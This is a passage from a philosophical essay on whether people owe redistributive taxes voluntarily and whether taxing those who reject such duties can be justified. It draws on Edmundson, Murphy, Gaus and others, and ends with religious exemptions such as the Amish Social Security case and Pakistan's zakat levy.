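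Another of Edmundson's characters is closer to her position. Kelly goes to a rough school where the principal ought to make all the pupils leave their pocketknives at home but has not done so. Pupils without knives are likely to be bullied. Edmundson argued that if the school has a rule against knives, Kelly has a duty to obey it, though the danger may outweigh the duty. That may satisfy his definition, but Kelly wants to know whether to leave her knife at home tomorrow, and surely she need not. The danger is no reason against making everyone leave their knives at home, because then nobody would have one to threaten her with. Nagel's argument about relative disadvantage works in the same way. How far it excuses someone depends on what that person would suffer by acting alone, and losing a flat is much less serious than being threatened with a knife at school.

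### The wrong side of the road

Laws seem to offer many easy counterexamples to Edmundson's view, because they create new duties. For example, nobody has a duty to drive on the left until a country has a rule of the road. Edmundson answered that, before there is such a rule, no principle requires anyone to force drivers onto the left either. A principle may require the state to make drivers keep to whichever side the law sets, but once the law sets a side, drivers also have a duty to keep to it.

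David Enoch suggested a better version. Suppose that driving on the right is much safer, perhaps because most people are right-handed and could manage the controls better that way. The state ought to make everyone drive on the right, but the law requires driving on the left. A driver plainly has no duty to drive on the right, and all three propositions seem to be true.

Edmundson replied that the state in this example has chosen a bad policy but has not committed an injustice. He doubted that a better traffic policy could be so important that failing to impose it would be wrong. He also argued that where lives are at stake, the duty exists without the law. If the state ought to forbid airlines to carry dangerously flammable goods, then airlines ought not to carry them even without a ban. But he did not discuss a difference between the two cases. An airline that leaves the goods behind makes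 its passengers safer at once, whereas a driver who moves to the right by herself may well kill somebody. If enough lives depended on the change, it would be wrong for the state not to make it, yet it would still be mad for one driver to start early. The example therefore refutes Edmundson's general claim. It does not help the tenth earner, however, because a gift of 10 does the households the same good whether or not anyone else gives.

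He had more trouble with football. In a friendly match, a player who handles the ball may be expected to own up and give the other side a free kick. In serious matches, players usually "play to the whistle", carrying on unless the referee stops them. Suppose Sally handles the ball and the referee misses it. She should be made to give up the ball, but nobody makes her, and under the convention she need not volunteer it.

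Edmundson replied that Sally may have a duty to give up the ball, but one outweighed by her loyalty to her team. Alternatively, he suggested, perhaps nobody ought to make her give it up, because referees have their own convention of not penalising what they did not see. Neither reply works for every possible version of the game. He admitted that the official rules could forbid players to correct their own unseen fouls while telling referees to penalise any foul they learned about. He could have narrowed his definition to exclude this case, but instead argued that taxation is too unlike football for the case to matter.

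He was mostly right, because both teams know the convention and benefit from it in turn, and owning up would put Sally's team at an unfair disadvantage in a contest meant to be fair. But the households are not competing with the earners and will never benefit from a missed tax bill. Edmundson observed that if Sally's rich mother sends the state more than it asks for, her family cannot complain that she has been unfair to them. The comparison is better where earners compete with one another, because an earner who pays voluntarily puts herself at a disadvantage to her rivals, like a player who calls her own fouls. Even then, if she kept quiet, the main losers would be the households, who are not in the competition.

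Edmundson recognised one other way to avoid the problem, which is to agree with Rawls that the difference principle applies only to institutions. But Cohen had spent years attacking that view, and Edmundson wondered whether he had undermined his own position by doing so. Edmundson also did not think Cohen's allowance for reasonable self-interest solved the problem. If it entitled rich people to keep the money a just state would tax, it would seem to entitle them to avoid the tax as well.

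It is hard to believe that duties to share exist only when somebody can enforce them. Edmundson imagined a piece of manna big enough to feed two starving people falling into the lap of one of them. That person must share it even if nobody can make them. Someone who thinks the households have the same kind of claim should conclude that the tenth earner owes her 10 now. Only people who think the claim is weaker, or that it is a claim on the earners as a group, can use Nagel's defence.

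### Paying for other people's refusal

So far the amount has been 10, each earner's share if all of them pay. When three do not, the seven who give can close the gap only by paying about 14.3 each. The philosopher Liam Murphy (1993) proposed in *The demands of beneficence* that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of a person because others are expected to do less. He called this limit the Compliance Condition. On his view, each of us should do as much good as we can, up to what our part would be if everybody did theirs, so the seven have done their duty once they have paid 10.

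Many critics of utilitarianism complain that it requires too much. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thought that these critics did little more than endorse the way things are. He objected instead that, because some people do not obey utilitarianism, it requires too much of those who do. He saw helping people as a joint project in which each person has a part, unlike the duty not to harm, which each of us has separately.

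Murphy's principle has a very unattractive consequence. In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children and could each easily save both. John refuses to help, and Jane saves one child. Murphy accepted that Jane has no duty to save the other.

Murphy did not think that a principle requiring Jane to go back would be unfair in the ordinary sense, since it would require the same of everybody. Horton disagrees. A prison warden might promise a prisoner extra rations for a month's extra work and then demand a second month. Cheating every other prisoner in the same way would not make this fair. Horton thinks it is unfair to make people carry more than an equitable share of a common burden, but that unfairness comes in degrees and other considerations can outweigh it. Jane must go back because the extra burden on her is trivial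 and a child will die otherwise. If the extra burden were very large, the unfairness might be decisive.

This view is more sensible than an absolute limit, and its results are plausible as the number of willing earners falls. If seven earners pay 14.3 each, they keep 85.7 each, and every household has its full 20 instead of 14. An extra 4.3 from each earner is small compared with that benefit. If only two earners were willing, each would have to pay 50 to raise the same 100, five times their original share, and they could reasonably refuse to pay that much. Horton does not say exactly where the limit lies.

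A different objection concerns why the others are not paying. In Peter Singer's example, ten adults are beside a pond in which ten children are drowning. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, ask whether the last adult's duty depends on whether the other nine walked away or were blocked by a fallen tree. Suppose three of the ten earners had lost everything in a fire. Only seven could then help, so Murphy's principle would require each of them to give a fair share of 14.3. If the three still have their money but refuse to give it, the fair share remains 10. The households need the same amount in both cases, and the seven can afford it equally well. It seems odd that the households should be entitled to less help when the three refuse to give than when they cannot.

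David Miller, the British theorist who treats popular beliefs as evidence about justice, has defended the difference by arguing, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska report, that people who refuse to help, unlike fallen trees, are moral agents and are responsible for what they fail to do. But a criminal's responsibility for an injury does not usually stop us from helping the victim. Another blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), points out that if the seven should not have to suffer for other people's failings, neither should the people in need, who would suffer much more.

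Even so, the seven have been treated unfairly. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) blames the people who default, not the principle that requires others to make up for them. Finley argues that defaulters wrong both the people they fail to help and those who have to do more as a result. Finley gives a real example from the Mediterranean. After a migrant boat sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than three hundred people, Italy used its navy for a year of search and rescue, which Finley credits with saving some 200,000 lives. Italy then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. It could complain that other countries were leaving it to do their work without concluding that its sailors should have let people drown.

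Governments face a version of the same question when people evade tax. Suppose the state imposes the tax of 10, three of the earners hide their money abroad, and the state raises the rate to 14.3 for the seven it can reach. If Murphy is right, the seven had no duty to give the extra 4.3. If Edmundson is also right, the state was not required to take it from them either. Yet governments routinely set tax rates knowing that some people will cheat, and it would be strange if the households had to receive less until every evader was caught. Horton's view allows the higher rate while the extra is small. It also gives the state a good reason to pursue the three, because the state is charging honest people for what the three have hidden.

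### What the ninth earner owes

None of these writers gives the ninth earner much of an excuse. Murphy's limit means that no one has to pay more than 10, but it does not let anyone pay less because others have defaulted. Edmundson, too, held that people must give their own fair share even when the state does not demand it and others keep theirs. Nagel might have told the ninth earner that he is too hard on himself and owes nothing until there is a tax. But if he just hasn't got round to paying, Cohen's bank order deals with that, and the ninth earner does not claim that paying would put him at a disadvantage.

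The state can justify compelling the ninth earner more easily than the tenth, since it need not overrule the ninth earner's opinion about what he owes. Chambers and Parvin, in *Coercive redistribution and public agreement*, note that coercion may be needed merely because selfishness or weakness of will keeps people from paying what they agree they owe. They also point out that an institution can calculate each person's contribution and tell people the amount without forcing anyone to pay. The state could reasonably try this with the ninth earner before compelling him. If he ignored the bill, he could hardly object to a penalty by saying that he didn't owe the money.

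If the seven have already covered for the ninth earner, he may no longer owe the money to the households. His missing 10 cost each of the seven about 1.4. Finley suggests that the unfairness of leaving others to pay should count in deciding what compensation defaulters owe them. So when the ninth earner finds the form, he should probably send the money to the seven.

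## Whether redistribution can be justified to those who reject it

The state has to overrule the tenth earner's opinion about what she owes to collect her 10. Many liberals find this troubling even if she is wrong. They think free and equal people may use the law against one another only if they can justify it to everyone who has to obey it, a demand philosophers call public justification. Someone who makes this demand might agree that the households need the money and that the earners can spare it, and still doubt whether the state may tax an earner who has heard the case and rejected it.

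### Actual and reasonable agreement

If justifying a tax to her required her actual agreement, as it does for Engelhardt, hardly any tax could be justified. Most defenders of public justification ask instead what she would have reason to accept if she reasoned well. They disagree about how much this imagined person may differ from the real one. As Bou-Habib (2016) explains in *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, the members of the American philosopher Gerald Gaus's imagined public keep the views of actual people and differ from them only in making no errors of logic. Rawls, in his later work, gave weight only to reasonable people, meaning those willing to cooperate with others on fair terms.

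Suppose the tenth earner opposes the tax because she added up her bills wrongly and thinks she could no longer pay them. Neither Rawls nor Gaus would let that objection block the tax. But if she opposes it because she has followed Nozick's argument without error, Gaus would have to count her objection. A follower of Rawls would first ask whether someone who raises that objection is willing to cooperate fairly.

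Some libertarians reject the demand that redistribution be justified to those who oppose it. Eric Mack, replying to Gaus in Cato Unbound's *Final Words (for now) on Liberalism, Reason, and Authority* (2011), argued that a person resisting an attack does not need a justification that appeals to the attacker's own values. This is surely right about violence, but it creates a problem for opponents of the tax. If 10 of the earner's 100 belongs to the households, collecting it is like taking back a bicycle from a thief who sees nothing wrong with theft. Mack would deny that it belongs to them, but then the dispute is about who has a right to the money, and the earner's values no longer matter. Defenders of public justification therefore need to explain why taxing someone differs from stopping an attacker. They usually answer that sensible people can disagree about tax in a way that they can't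 about assault.

### Three reasons to compel people

Chambers and Parvin asked how liberals can answer the libertarian challenge of charity. They found three reasons for making redistribution compulsory: some people disagree about what justice requires, some are unreasonable, and some accept what justice requires but are too selfish or weak-willed to do it. The reasons a liberal can use depend on where they think principles of justice get their authority.

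| Reason for compelling someone | Comprehensive liberals | Political liberals | Deliberative democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong about justice | Yes | Only by appeal to an imagined agreement | No |
| She is unreasonable | Yes | Yes, but this is hard to separate from being wrong | The same difficulty |
| She accepts the duty but won't pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comprehensive liberals, such as Joseph Raz and Will Kymlicka, base politics on substantive values, above all personal autonomy. On their view, people need resources to work out how they want to live and then to live that way, and everyone's equal right to this outweighs an earner's interest in keeping her money. If the tenth earner disagrees, they would say she is mistaken and the state may tax her anyway.

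Political liberals, such as Charles Larmore and the later Rawls, object to treating citizens this way when their religion or culture gives autonomy a lower place. They want principles that people with very different outlooks could all accept. But if a principle gets its authority from agreement, a citizen's disagreement counts against the principle and can't justify forcing her to comply. An imagined agreement avoids this problem, because real people can fail to live up to it. Deliberative democrats such as Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson instead hold that the reasoning behind binding laws "must survive the test of actual deliberation". Chambers and Parvin conclude that if some citizens remain unconvinced, the tax lacks legitimacy, and enforcing it won't make it legitimate.

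That conclusion depends on a rather quick step from deliberation to unanimity. A town meeting can test the case for a tax by hearing the tenth earner's objections and trying to answer them, and then hold a vote that she loses. Deliberative democrats would still have to explain why the result binds her, but they need not let one unconvinced person block the tax.

Chambers and Parvin doubt that a political liberal can avoid calling her mistaken by calling her unreasonable instead. Deciding whether she is willing to cooperate on fair terms requires some view of which terms are fair. If fair terms include supporting the households, everyone who rejects the tax is unreasonable by definition, and calling her unreasonable amounts to calling her mistaken. If they don't, she seems perfectly reasonable, since she keeps her contracts, respects other people's property, and will discuss the tax with anyone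 who asks.

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong has tried to avoid the difficulty by applying the test to the reasons for a law rather than to the law itself. As Lister (2011) explains in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, Quong considers a law legitimate if values that all reasonable citizens share could plausibly support it, even if some citizens weigh those values differently. The tenth earner cares about freedom and fairness, as the others do, so her different conclusion would not block the tax. Lister objects that the same reasoning would permit laws that political liberals wanted to exclude. For example, the state could ban smoking because everyone values health, even though smokers reasonably give more weight to pleasure. This is a problem for people who want the state to stay out of arguments about the good life, but a minor one for people whose main concern is feeding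 the households.

These liberals can all appeal to weak motivation, which Chambers and Parvin consider the weakest of the three reasons because it justifies compulsion only as an expedient. It applies to the ninth earner but not to the tenth. Chambers and Parvin conclude that the more closely liberals try to follow what citizens actually want, the less they can justify making citizens pay.

### Whether an ethos would make the tax unjust

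Chambers and Parvin then argue that Cohen, despite his hostility to libertarians, must concede the challenge of charity. He thought that a just society normally needs an egalitarian ethos. If so, they argue, such an ethos must also be enough for justice. A doctor who turns down £25,000 a year to help the badly off would surely pay her share of tax without a threat, so the state would only need to send her a bill. Compulsion would then be unnecessary, and a liberal who gives priority to liberty must regard unnecessary compulsion as unjust. Cohen's own reply to Nagel, that willing givers can use a standing order, supports their argument.

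Chambers and Parvin point out that the claim that the ethos is necessary would be trivial if it meant only that a perfect society has no selfish people. They also think that justice comes in degrees, so they take Cohen to mean that a society without the ethos falls seriously short of justice.

The step from "necessary" to "enough" is less secure. Chambers and Parvin rely on the idea that people who make large sacrifices at work would also make the easier sacrifice of paying a bill. That is probably true of most of them. But Cohen described an ethos as something that informs "society at large", and a society can have an ethos of honesty while containing some thieves. If eight or nine people in ten shared his egalitarian outlook, it might hold down the pay of doctors and lawyers and still leave someone like the tenth earner with her 100. And a doctor who has never haggled over her salary might,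 like the ninth earner, leave her bills unpaid in a drawer. So the conclusion holds only if everyone in a society has the ethos and reliably acts on it.

Chambers and Parvin consider whether people with the ethos might still need the law for assurance. They answer that such people would hesitate only if they didn't know how widely others shared their outlook, and that information can solve this without force. Cohen wrote that either "a state-imposed duty" or "a general ethos of giving" could solve the problem. A contract might be enough for ten earners, but millions of strangers would need something like a published list. The list could show what each person had paid, but not whether the amount was right, because some might have understated their incomes. Penalties for false returns give people a reason to trust the list. Chambers and Parvin could reply that nobody with the ethos would lie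 about their income, but this would reassure citizens only if they already knew that others had the ethos, which is what they were unsure of. Chambers and Parvin also doubt that a lack of assurance entitles anyone to keep the money, and this is a better answer to the eighth earner than a list.

Perhaps law could also create the ethos. Chambers and Parvin compare taxpayers to children whose parents make them eat politely and who later do so unprompted. They accept that people newly liable to pay might need compulsion for a time, but if adults need it permanently, it isn't clear that they have an ethos at all. Even if each person needs compulsion only briefly, this view allows a permanent law that applies to everyone, because new people start earning every year and a tax office could hardly fine only beginners. Manners also last partly because other people at the table notice bad ones, whereas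 people fill in tax returns alone.

There is a little evidence on whether paying taxes makes people more willing to pay them. Bou-Habib cites cross-country studies that found less evasion where tax rates were higher, and another study that found people in high-tax places more willing to pay. High taxes may have made people more willing, but it is just as possible that people who were already willing voted for high taxes.

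The last step, that unnecessary compulsion is unjust, is reasonable up to a point. A liberal should want some reason for threatening people who would pay anyway. Kant's argument provides one, because a law lets the households count on the money.

Chambers and Parvin think Cohen must accept that, where the ethos is missing, compulsion is needed only when people feel it is unjustified, and that even then it will not bring about justice. They seem to overlook that justice comes in degrees. A tax can make a society less unjust without making it just, and Cohen never claimed more for taxes than that. He also did not need taxpayers to agree, since he could tell the tenth earner that she is mistaken, as a comprehensive liberal would. Chambers and Parvin add that if the state can take over from the ethos when it fails, Scheffler was right and nobody needs the ethos. But Cohen could repeat that the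 state lacks the information to replace the ethos fully. Their argument is a serious problem only for someone who wants Cohen's ethos and also thinks that justice depends on citizens' agreement.

### Gaus and the person who objects most

Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, argued that taking the demand for public justification seriously favours smaller government. In his view, a law is justified if each person, judging by their own values, thinks it better than having no law on the subject, even if they do not think it the best possible. Lister reproduces Gaus's example of four citizens who rank four proposals.

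| | Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C | D |
| Second | B | A | A | A |
| Third | C | D | B | B |
| Fourth | No law | No law | D | No law |
| Worst | D | C | No law | C |

Only A and B rank above "no law" in every column. Gaus called such proposals eligible, and he thought the four could choose between them by voting or some other reasonable procedure. Charlie's favourite is ineligible because Betty and Doris would rather have no law, and Alf's preference for no law is enough on its own to rule out Doris's favourite.

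The people who object most to a type of law therefore set the limit for everyone. Gaus imagined a group he called Millians, after John Stuart Mill, who object to coercion more strongly than other people do. Suppose most citizens would accept a tax of up to 60 on an income of 100 rather than have no law at all, but the Millians would accept only up to 30. Then no tax above 30 is eligible, however many people want one. Gaus concluded that public justification is compatible with a wide range of liberal views, including egalitarian ones but not socialism, and that it tends to favour limited government and low taxes.

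This argument works only if higher taxes are more coercive than lower ones. Will Wilkinson, another writer sympathetic to free markets, had questioned this, observing that a mugger does not coerce his victims more if their wallets are fuller. Gaus replied, in a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *A Procapitalist Philosopher*, that more people will evade a higher tax, so the state will have to pursue and punish more of them. He also thought that a tax of 80 per cent makes many activities so expensive that they are "effectively closed". The studies of evasion count against his prediction, and Bou-Habib adds that countries such as Denmark and Sweden collect high taxes without draconian policing. The point about closed options is stronger, though it hardly applies to a tax of 10 on an income of 100.

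Someone might also deny that taxes coerce anyone, since threats normally aim to stop people from doing something, while a government wants its taxpayers to keep earning. Gaus answered with an incident from 1918, when Germany demanded the right to move materials across the neutral Netherlands and threatened the Dutch if they refused. This was still a threat, even though many observers believed Germany hoped they would refuse.

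### The same test for property

A more fundamental egalitarian reply to Gaus is that laws protecting property coerce people too. Bou-Habib, who takes the argument from Cohen, imagines that one man owns a town house and a country house while another is homeless. If the state protects both houses, it threatens the homeless man with punishment for moving into either. If it transfers the town house to him, it threatens the owner with punishment for refusing to hand it over and the homeless man with punishment for taking the country house. Each case involves two threats, so redistribution changes who faces them but not how many there are.

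Counting threats is a crude way to measure coercion. Lister repeats a well-known example of Charles Taylor's: a country with a great many traffic lights and freedom of religion is not more coercive than one with neither, even though the lights stop people far more often. Coercion should be measured by how important the closed options are to people. Bou-Habib similarly argues that a ban on using buses is a nuisance to someone with a car but a disaster for someone without one. By that measure, keeping a hungry parent away from food is a more serious use of force than taking 10 from someone who has 100. Boettcher argues that governments can also coerce by failing to act, since a state that does not restrict inheritance or guarantee health care may expose people to coercion it could have prevented.

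If property law needs the same justification as tax, the poor can object to it as well. Lister's paper includes a ranking he calls "Far Left", for people who prefer no property law to property law without redistribution. Suppose a parent in one of the five households thinks this way, because without property law the family could at least take food.

| | Parent in a household | Seven willing earners | Tenth earner |
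|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Property law with the tax | Property law with the tax | Property law without the tax |
| Second | No property law | Property law without the tax | Property law with the tax |
| Worst | Property law without the tax | No property law | No property law |

The arrangement with the tax is the only one they all prefer to having no property law. Gaus's own method therefore lets the parent veto untaxed property, and the tenth earner's objection fails because she would lose far more without the police than she loses to the tax. The poor can set a minimum for redistribution in the same way that the Millians set a maximum. Gaus noted that having "no law" on a subject need not mean chaos, because people could still coordinate through custom. The parent's preference for no property law over untaxed property may therefore be less rash than it looks, even though lawlessness is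 usually worst for the weak.

The tenth earner might ask to consider the questions separately, arguing that we should have property law because everyone wants it, but not the tax, because some people don't. Lister shows that much depends on whether this is allowed. If governments could combine any policies they liked, they could force people to pay for opera by packaging it with property law, since nearly everyone would prefer the package to having neither. Gaus's rule was that two issues are separate only if no reasonable person's view of one depends on what happens with the other. Nobody finds property law intolerable unless the state pays for opera, but the hungry parent does find it intolerable unless the state feeds people who own too little, so the tax and property law have to be considered together.

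A stricter version of the principle would require everyone to accept each additional bit of coercion, not just the whole package. Lister observes that this would come close to making "the barely reasonable libertarian" a dictator. In an exchange with Lister, Gaus rejected this version because some laws do no good until they are fairly extensive. A very low tax, for instance, might cover the cost of the tax office but leave nothing to feed anyone. Yet Bou-Habib reads Gaus's 2011 book, *The Order of Public Reason*, as asking people to approve coercion one increment at a time, starting from a state with low taxes. If property law coerces the poor as much as tax coerces the rich, there is at least as much reason to start with an egalitarian state and require everyone's approval before cutting its taxes.

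### Whether property comes first

Gaus answered this in the same book by arguing that people who disagree deeply about how to live have reason to settle some rights, including private property, before they discuss taxes or economic systems. Property gives each owner an area in which their decisions are final, so people don't have to agree on everything. On his view, once these rights are settled, the state only upholds them when it protects property, but taking property is coercion that needs a further justification. Bou-Habib compares this with our rights over our own bodies. A state coerces people in the objectionable sense if it takes their kidneys for redistribution, but not if it stops others from stealing them.

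Bou-Habib accepts that people need some private property but points out that the argument doesn't establish how much. A home, a garden and some savings might be enough. Giving the households money also gives them an area where they can make their own decisions, so a tax may be one way of dividing control among people who disagree. Gaus can say that the tax violates property rights only if he first shows that those rights cover the earner's whole 100. He cannot show that by arguing that people need some area of their own.

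Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel (2002) drew a stronger conclusion in *The myth of ownership*. They argued that tax does not take what people already own, because what they own depends on a system of laws that includes the tax. On this view, the tenth earner would seem to have no complaint even if the state took 95 of her 100. *Taxation and the moral authority of conventions* defends a more moderate position, on which tax can be part of the rules of property, but the reasons for having such rules entitle owners to something, so an excessive tax wrongs them. That seems right. A tax of 10 is unlikely to be excessive, but one of 80 might be.

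The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who favoured unanimity long before Gaus, recognised that it matters what people start with. Patten explains in *Public Good Fairness* that Wicksell wanted every taxpayer to gain on balance from most kinds of public spending, but assumed that the initial distribution of resources was just. Rawls adopted Wicksell's principle for extras that some citizens happen to want, such as public fireworks, but not for the taxes that justice itself requires. If the tenth earner's fair share is 90, giving her a veto over the tax lets her bargain with money that isn't rightfully hers.

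Gaus's theory may not help her in any case. According to Bou-Habib, Gaus thought people who reasoned without error would accept minimal welfare rights, because everyone needs certain basic things to act at all. The five households are short of what they need, so Gaus would probably have allowed at least part of the tax and perhaps all of it. His argument is against redistribution that goes beyond basic needs, such as a tax on large inheritances meant to make a society more equal.

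### The tenth earner, sincere and insincere

A comprehensive liberal can tell the tenth earner that she is wrong and tax her anyway. Gaus would have to show her that, by her own values, property law with the tax is better than no property law. She may well agree, but this is a low standard. She would also prefer a tax of 40 to losing police protection, and the households might accept 14 each, or less, if the alternative were lawlessness. A law that passes Gaus's test can therefore be quite unfair to either side.

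Lister thinks it would be a mistake to make public justification a condition of a law's authority, so the tenth earner may still have to obey if she remains unconvinced. Reasonable people disagree about how to measure coercion and about what the alternative to a law would be, so they will also disagree about which laws are publicly justified. The tenth earner might decide that the tax doesn't bind her, while the hungry parent decides that the law against shoplifting doesn't bind him, and both could cite the same principle. Lister would treat public justification as an ideal for lawmakers. She would have no veto, but she could still expect them to look for a scheme that she has reason to accept. If two schemes would feed the households equally well and she has a principled objection to only one, they should choose the other.

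Suppose she privately believes she owes the 10 and denies it only to keep the money. If the state needed her actual agreement, a lie would exempt her from the tax just as sincere disagreement would. The other earners could tell the same lie, and the households might get nothing. Gaus and Rawls avoid this problem because neither makes her statements decisive. Her own values support the tax, so it is justifiable to her whatever she says. The state can compel her for the same reason it can compel the ninth earner, who doesn't deny the debt.

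Officials can't tell which kind of person she is. They might notice that she complains when her neighbours skip their turn at a shared task, which would suggest that she does believe in such duties. She may not be sure herself, since people are easily persuaded by arguments that save them money. This uncertainty matters only if sincere dissenters have a right not to pay. If the tax is justifiable even to someone who honestly rejects it, officials can collect the 10 without finding out what she believes.

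## Laws that excuse people according to their beliefs about what they owe

A few laws require officials to look into what a taxpayer believes. In the United States, such laws mostly excuse people who belong to religious groups whose members look after one another. In Pakistan, they excuse Muslims from a charge that their school of religious law does not recognise.

### The Amish and Social Security

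The Old Order Amish, a Christian community, think it sinful not to provide for their own elderly and needy members. They therefore object to Social Security, the federal system of pensions and disability benefits, and to Medicare, which covers older people's medical costs. Self-employed Americans normally pay about 15 per cent of their earnings towards these programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Tax on Self-Employment Income* (2022), members of certain religious groups can apply for an exemption.

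Applicants must belong to a recognised sect whose established teachings make them conscientiously opposed to accepting insurance benefits, private or public. They must give up all Social Security and Medicare benefits, including any they could have claimed through someone else's earnings, such as a widow's benefits. The Commissioner of Social Security must also find that the sect has existed since the end of 1950 and that its members have long provided for their dependants at a reasonable level, given their general standard of living. If the sect stops meeting this standard of provision, its members lose the exemption.

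Belief alone does not qualify a person for the exemption. In 1976 the U.S. Tax Court refused it to a follower of the Indian religious teacher Sai Baba who opposed insurance on religious grounds, because the faith did not provide for its dependent members. The Supreme Court mentioned the case in *United States v. Lee* (1982).

Congress sets looser conditions for the clergy. Ministers need only state that they oppose, on grounds of conscience or religion, accepting public insurance for their work as ministers, and that they have told the body that ordained them of their opposition. Officials check that ministers understand the grounds for the exemption and are applying on those grounds, but nobody checks whether their church will support them in old age. Ministers cannot revoke the exemption, even if they later change their minds.

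An Amish farmer who leaves his church at fifty starts paying Social Security tax again, but the Social Security Administration (2004) does not count what he earned while exempt towards his benefits. He has little time left to build up a pension, and his former community may no longer feel obliged to support him.

### Lee's employees

Lee was an Amish farmer and carpenter who employed several other Amish between 1970 and 1977. He did not deduct Social Security tax from their wages or pay the employer's share, and the tax authorities billed him for more than $27,000. He paid $91, the amount due for one quarter, and sued for a refund. The exemption then covered only self-employed people, so Lee had to argue that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom entitled him to an exemption as well. A lower court agreed, but all nine justices of the Supreme Court ruled against him.

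The government had argued that paying the tax would not threaten Amish religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger refused to consider this, because courts "are not arbiters of scriptural interpretation". He accepted Lee's account of his faith and concluded that the tax restricted his religious freedom. But Burger held that the state may impose such a restriction if it is essential to an overriding public interest, and that a national insurance system could not stay solvent without compulsory contributions. He also saw no principled way to excuse Lee from paying for pensions without also excusing someone who thought war a sin from paying the part of their income tax that goes to the army.

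Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the result, did distinguish the Amish from the typical objector, who cannot offer the government an equivalent substitute for the money. The Amish had their own welfare system, and Stevens thought that excusing Amish employers would probably even help Social Security's finances, since their workers would give up their benefits. This is a good answer to the comparison with the army. He voted against Lee anyway, because he did not want the government weighing one religion's claims against another's, and because tax exemptions would give everyone "an economic motivation to join the favored sects". Both worries also count against the exemption that Congress had already granted.

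Burger also argued that excusing an employer imposes the employer's faith on the workers. But Lee's workers were Amish too, and Congress has since addressed this concern with an exemption that he and they could use today. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Exemption for employers and their employees*, neither the employer nor the workers owe Social Security tax if both belong to a qualifying sect and have approved exemptions.

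The Amish may have held the same beliefs and helped one another in the same ways under both laws. If so, either one of the laws treated people like Lee unfairly, or a legislature could fairly choose either. We cannot tell which from the statutes. We cannot tell from the judgment either, because the justices were deciding whether the Constitution required Congress to excuse Lee, and a tax can be constitutional but unfair.

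### Medical bills without a promise

President Barack Obama's health reform required most Americans to have health insurance from 2014. The U.S. Code's *Requirement to maintain minimum essential coverage* excuses the Amish and similar sects. It also excuses members of health care sharing ministries, which are charities whose members pay one another's medical bills. The members must hold common ethical or religious beliefs and share their expenses according to them. The ministry must let members stay after they become ill and have an independent audit every year. It or a predecessor must also have shared bills continuously since the end of 1999.

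Health care sharing ministries must also combine belief with mutual provision, but the provision can be much weaker than among the Amish, and no official has to find it reasonable. Under the Texas Insurance Code's *Treatment as Health Care Sharing Ministry*, a ministry matches participants who have medical bills with others who can currently afford to help, and they contribute with "no assumption of risk or promise to pay". The Arizona Legislature's *Health care sharing ministries* provides that what ministries do is not insurance business. The Congressional Research Service's *Applicability of Federal Requirements to Selected Health Coverage Arrangements* lists ministries among arrangements that do not necessarily meet federal insurance rules.

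Suppose a member in Texas contributes $400 a month for five years and then faces a $60,000 bill for heart surgery. The other members may well pay it. If they don't, she cannot hold them to it, because they never promised to pay. In Engelhardt's terms, she would have suffered a misfortune, even though she contributed as faithfully as the people in his town with a treatment fund. The ministry cannot end her membership because she is ill, but that doesn't determine how much of the bill anyone else will pay. If she can't pay the rest herself, the hospital may have to absorb the loss, so people outside the ministry also bear some of the risk.

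The exemption matters less than it did, because Congress passed an act in December 2017 that reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero. The requirement to have insurance is still in the statute. At its highest, the penalty was $695 for an adult or 2.5 per cent of income above a threshold, whichever was greater, up to a ceiling. Removing it presumably did not change what healthy people owed to a common insurance pool.

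### Zakat from bank accounts

Zakat, one of the five pillars of Islam, is the part of their wealth that Muslims must give to the poor each year. Most countries leave it to individuals. According to Gieraths's *Social Welfare through Islamization in Pakistan*, Pakistan once had a voluntary scheme that let people deposit zakat at post offices, but dropped it for lack of response. In 1980 the military ruler Zia ul-Haq made payment compulsory by ordinance. If an account holds more than the value of about 612 grams of silver on the first day of Ramadan, the bank deducts 2.5 per cent of the whole balance. The ordinance still applied in Islamabad in 2025, when the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Zakat and Ushr (Amendment) Bill, 2025* (2025) proposed to modernise its wording on disability. Balochistan province has its own law, the Government of Balochistan's *Zakat Ushr Act 2012* (2012).

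Shia Muslims resisted Pakistan's zakat levy, and people can now claim an exemption by declaring their faith. On the *Zakat declaration form* (2016) from the insurer Jubilee Life, customers swear by Allah that they are Muslim and name the recognised school of Islamic law they follow. They also swear that this school does not require its followers to pay zakat on the listed assets in the way the ordinance sets out. The form cites a Supreme Court decision of March 1999. Sunni Muslims can also file an exemption certificate, but the newspaper Dawn reported in 2012 that few people seemed to know this.

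Of all these exemptions, this one comes closest to excusing people for belief alone. A recognised school must endorse the belief, but people do not have to show that they support the poor in some other way.

Many people avoid the levy without filing a declaration, by emptying their accounts for a few days. The threshold averaged 25,856 rupees between 2002 and 2010. At that threshold, someone with 26,000 rupees in the bank would have paid 650, but could have avoided the levy by withdrawing 200 beforehand. Choudhary and Limodio (2016), in *Deposit Volatility, Liquidity and Long-Term Investment*, found that deposits across Pakistan fell by about 1.8 per cent in the month of the levy and took two or three months to recover. The fall was smaller when a high silver price raised the threshold. A later version of the research, summarised by Subramanyam in *Liquidity Risk Dries Long Term Credit and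 Hampers Investments*, found that deposits in cities with a Sunni majority fell by 5 per cent during Ramadan compared with those elsewhere. These comparisons make it unlikely that people were only withdrawing money to spend during Ramadan.

People who withdrew money to avoid the levy were not necessarily refusing to give zakat. Between 1980 and 1984, voluntary payments made up about 0.1 per cent of the zakat the state collected, but Gieraths found in interviews that many people preferred to give their zakat themselves. Some distrusted the local committees that distributed the money. Others doubted that a compulsory deduction still counted as worship. Their objection was almost the opposite of the tenth earner's, because they accepted the duty and thought the state was preventing them from fulfilling it.

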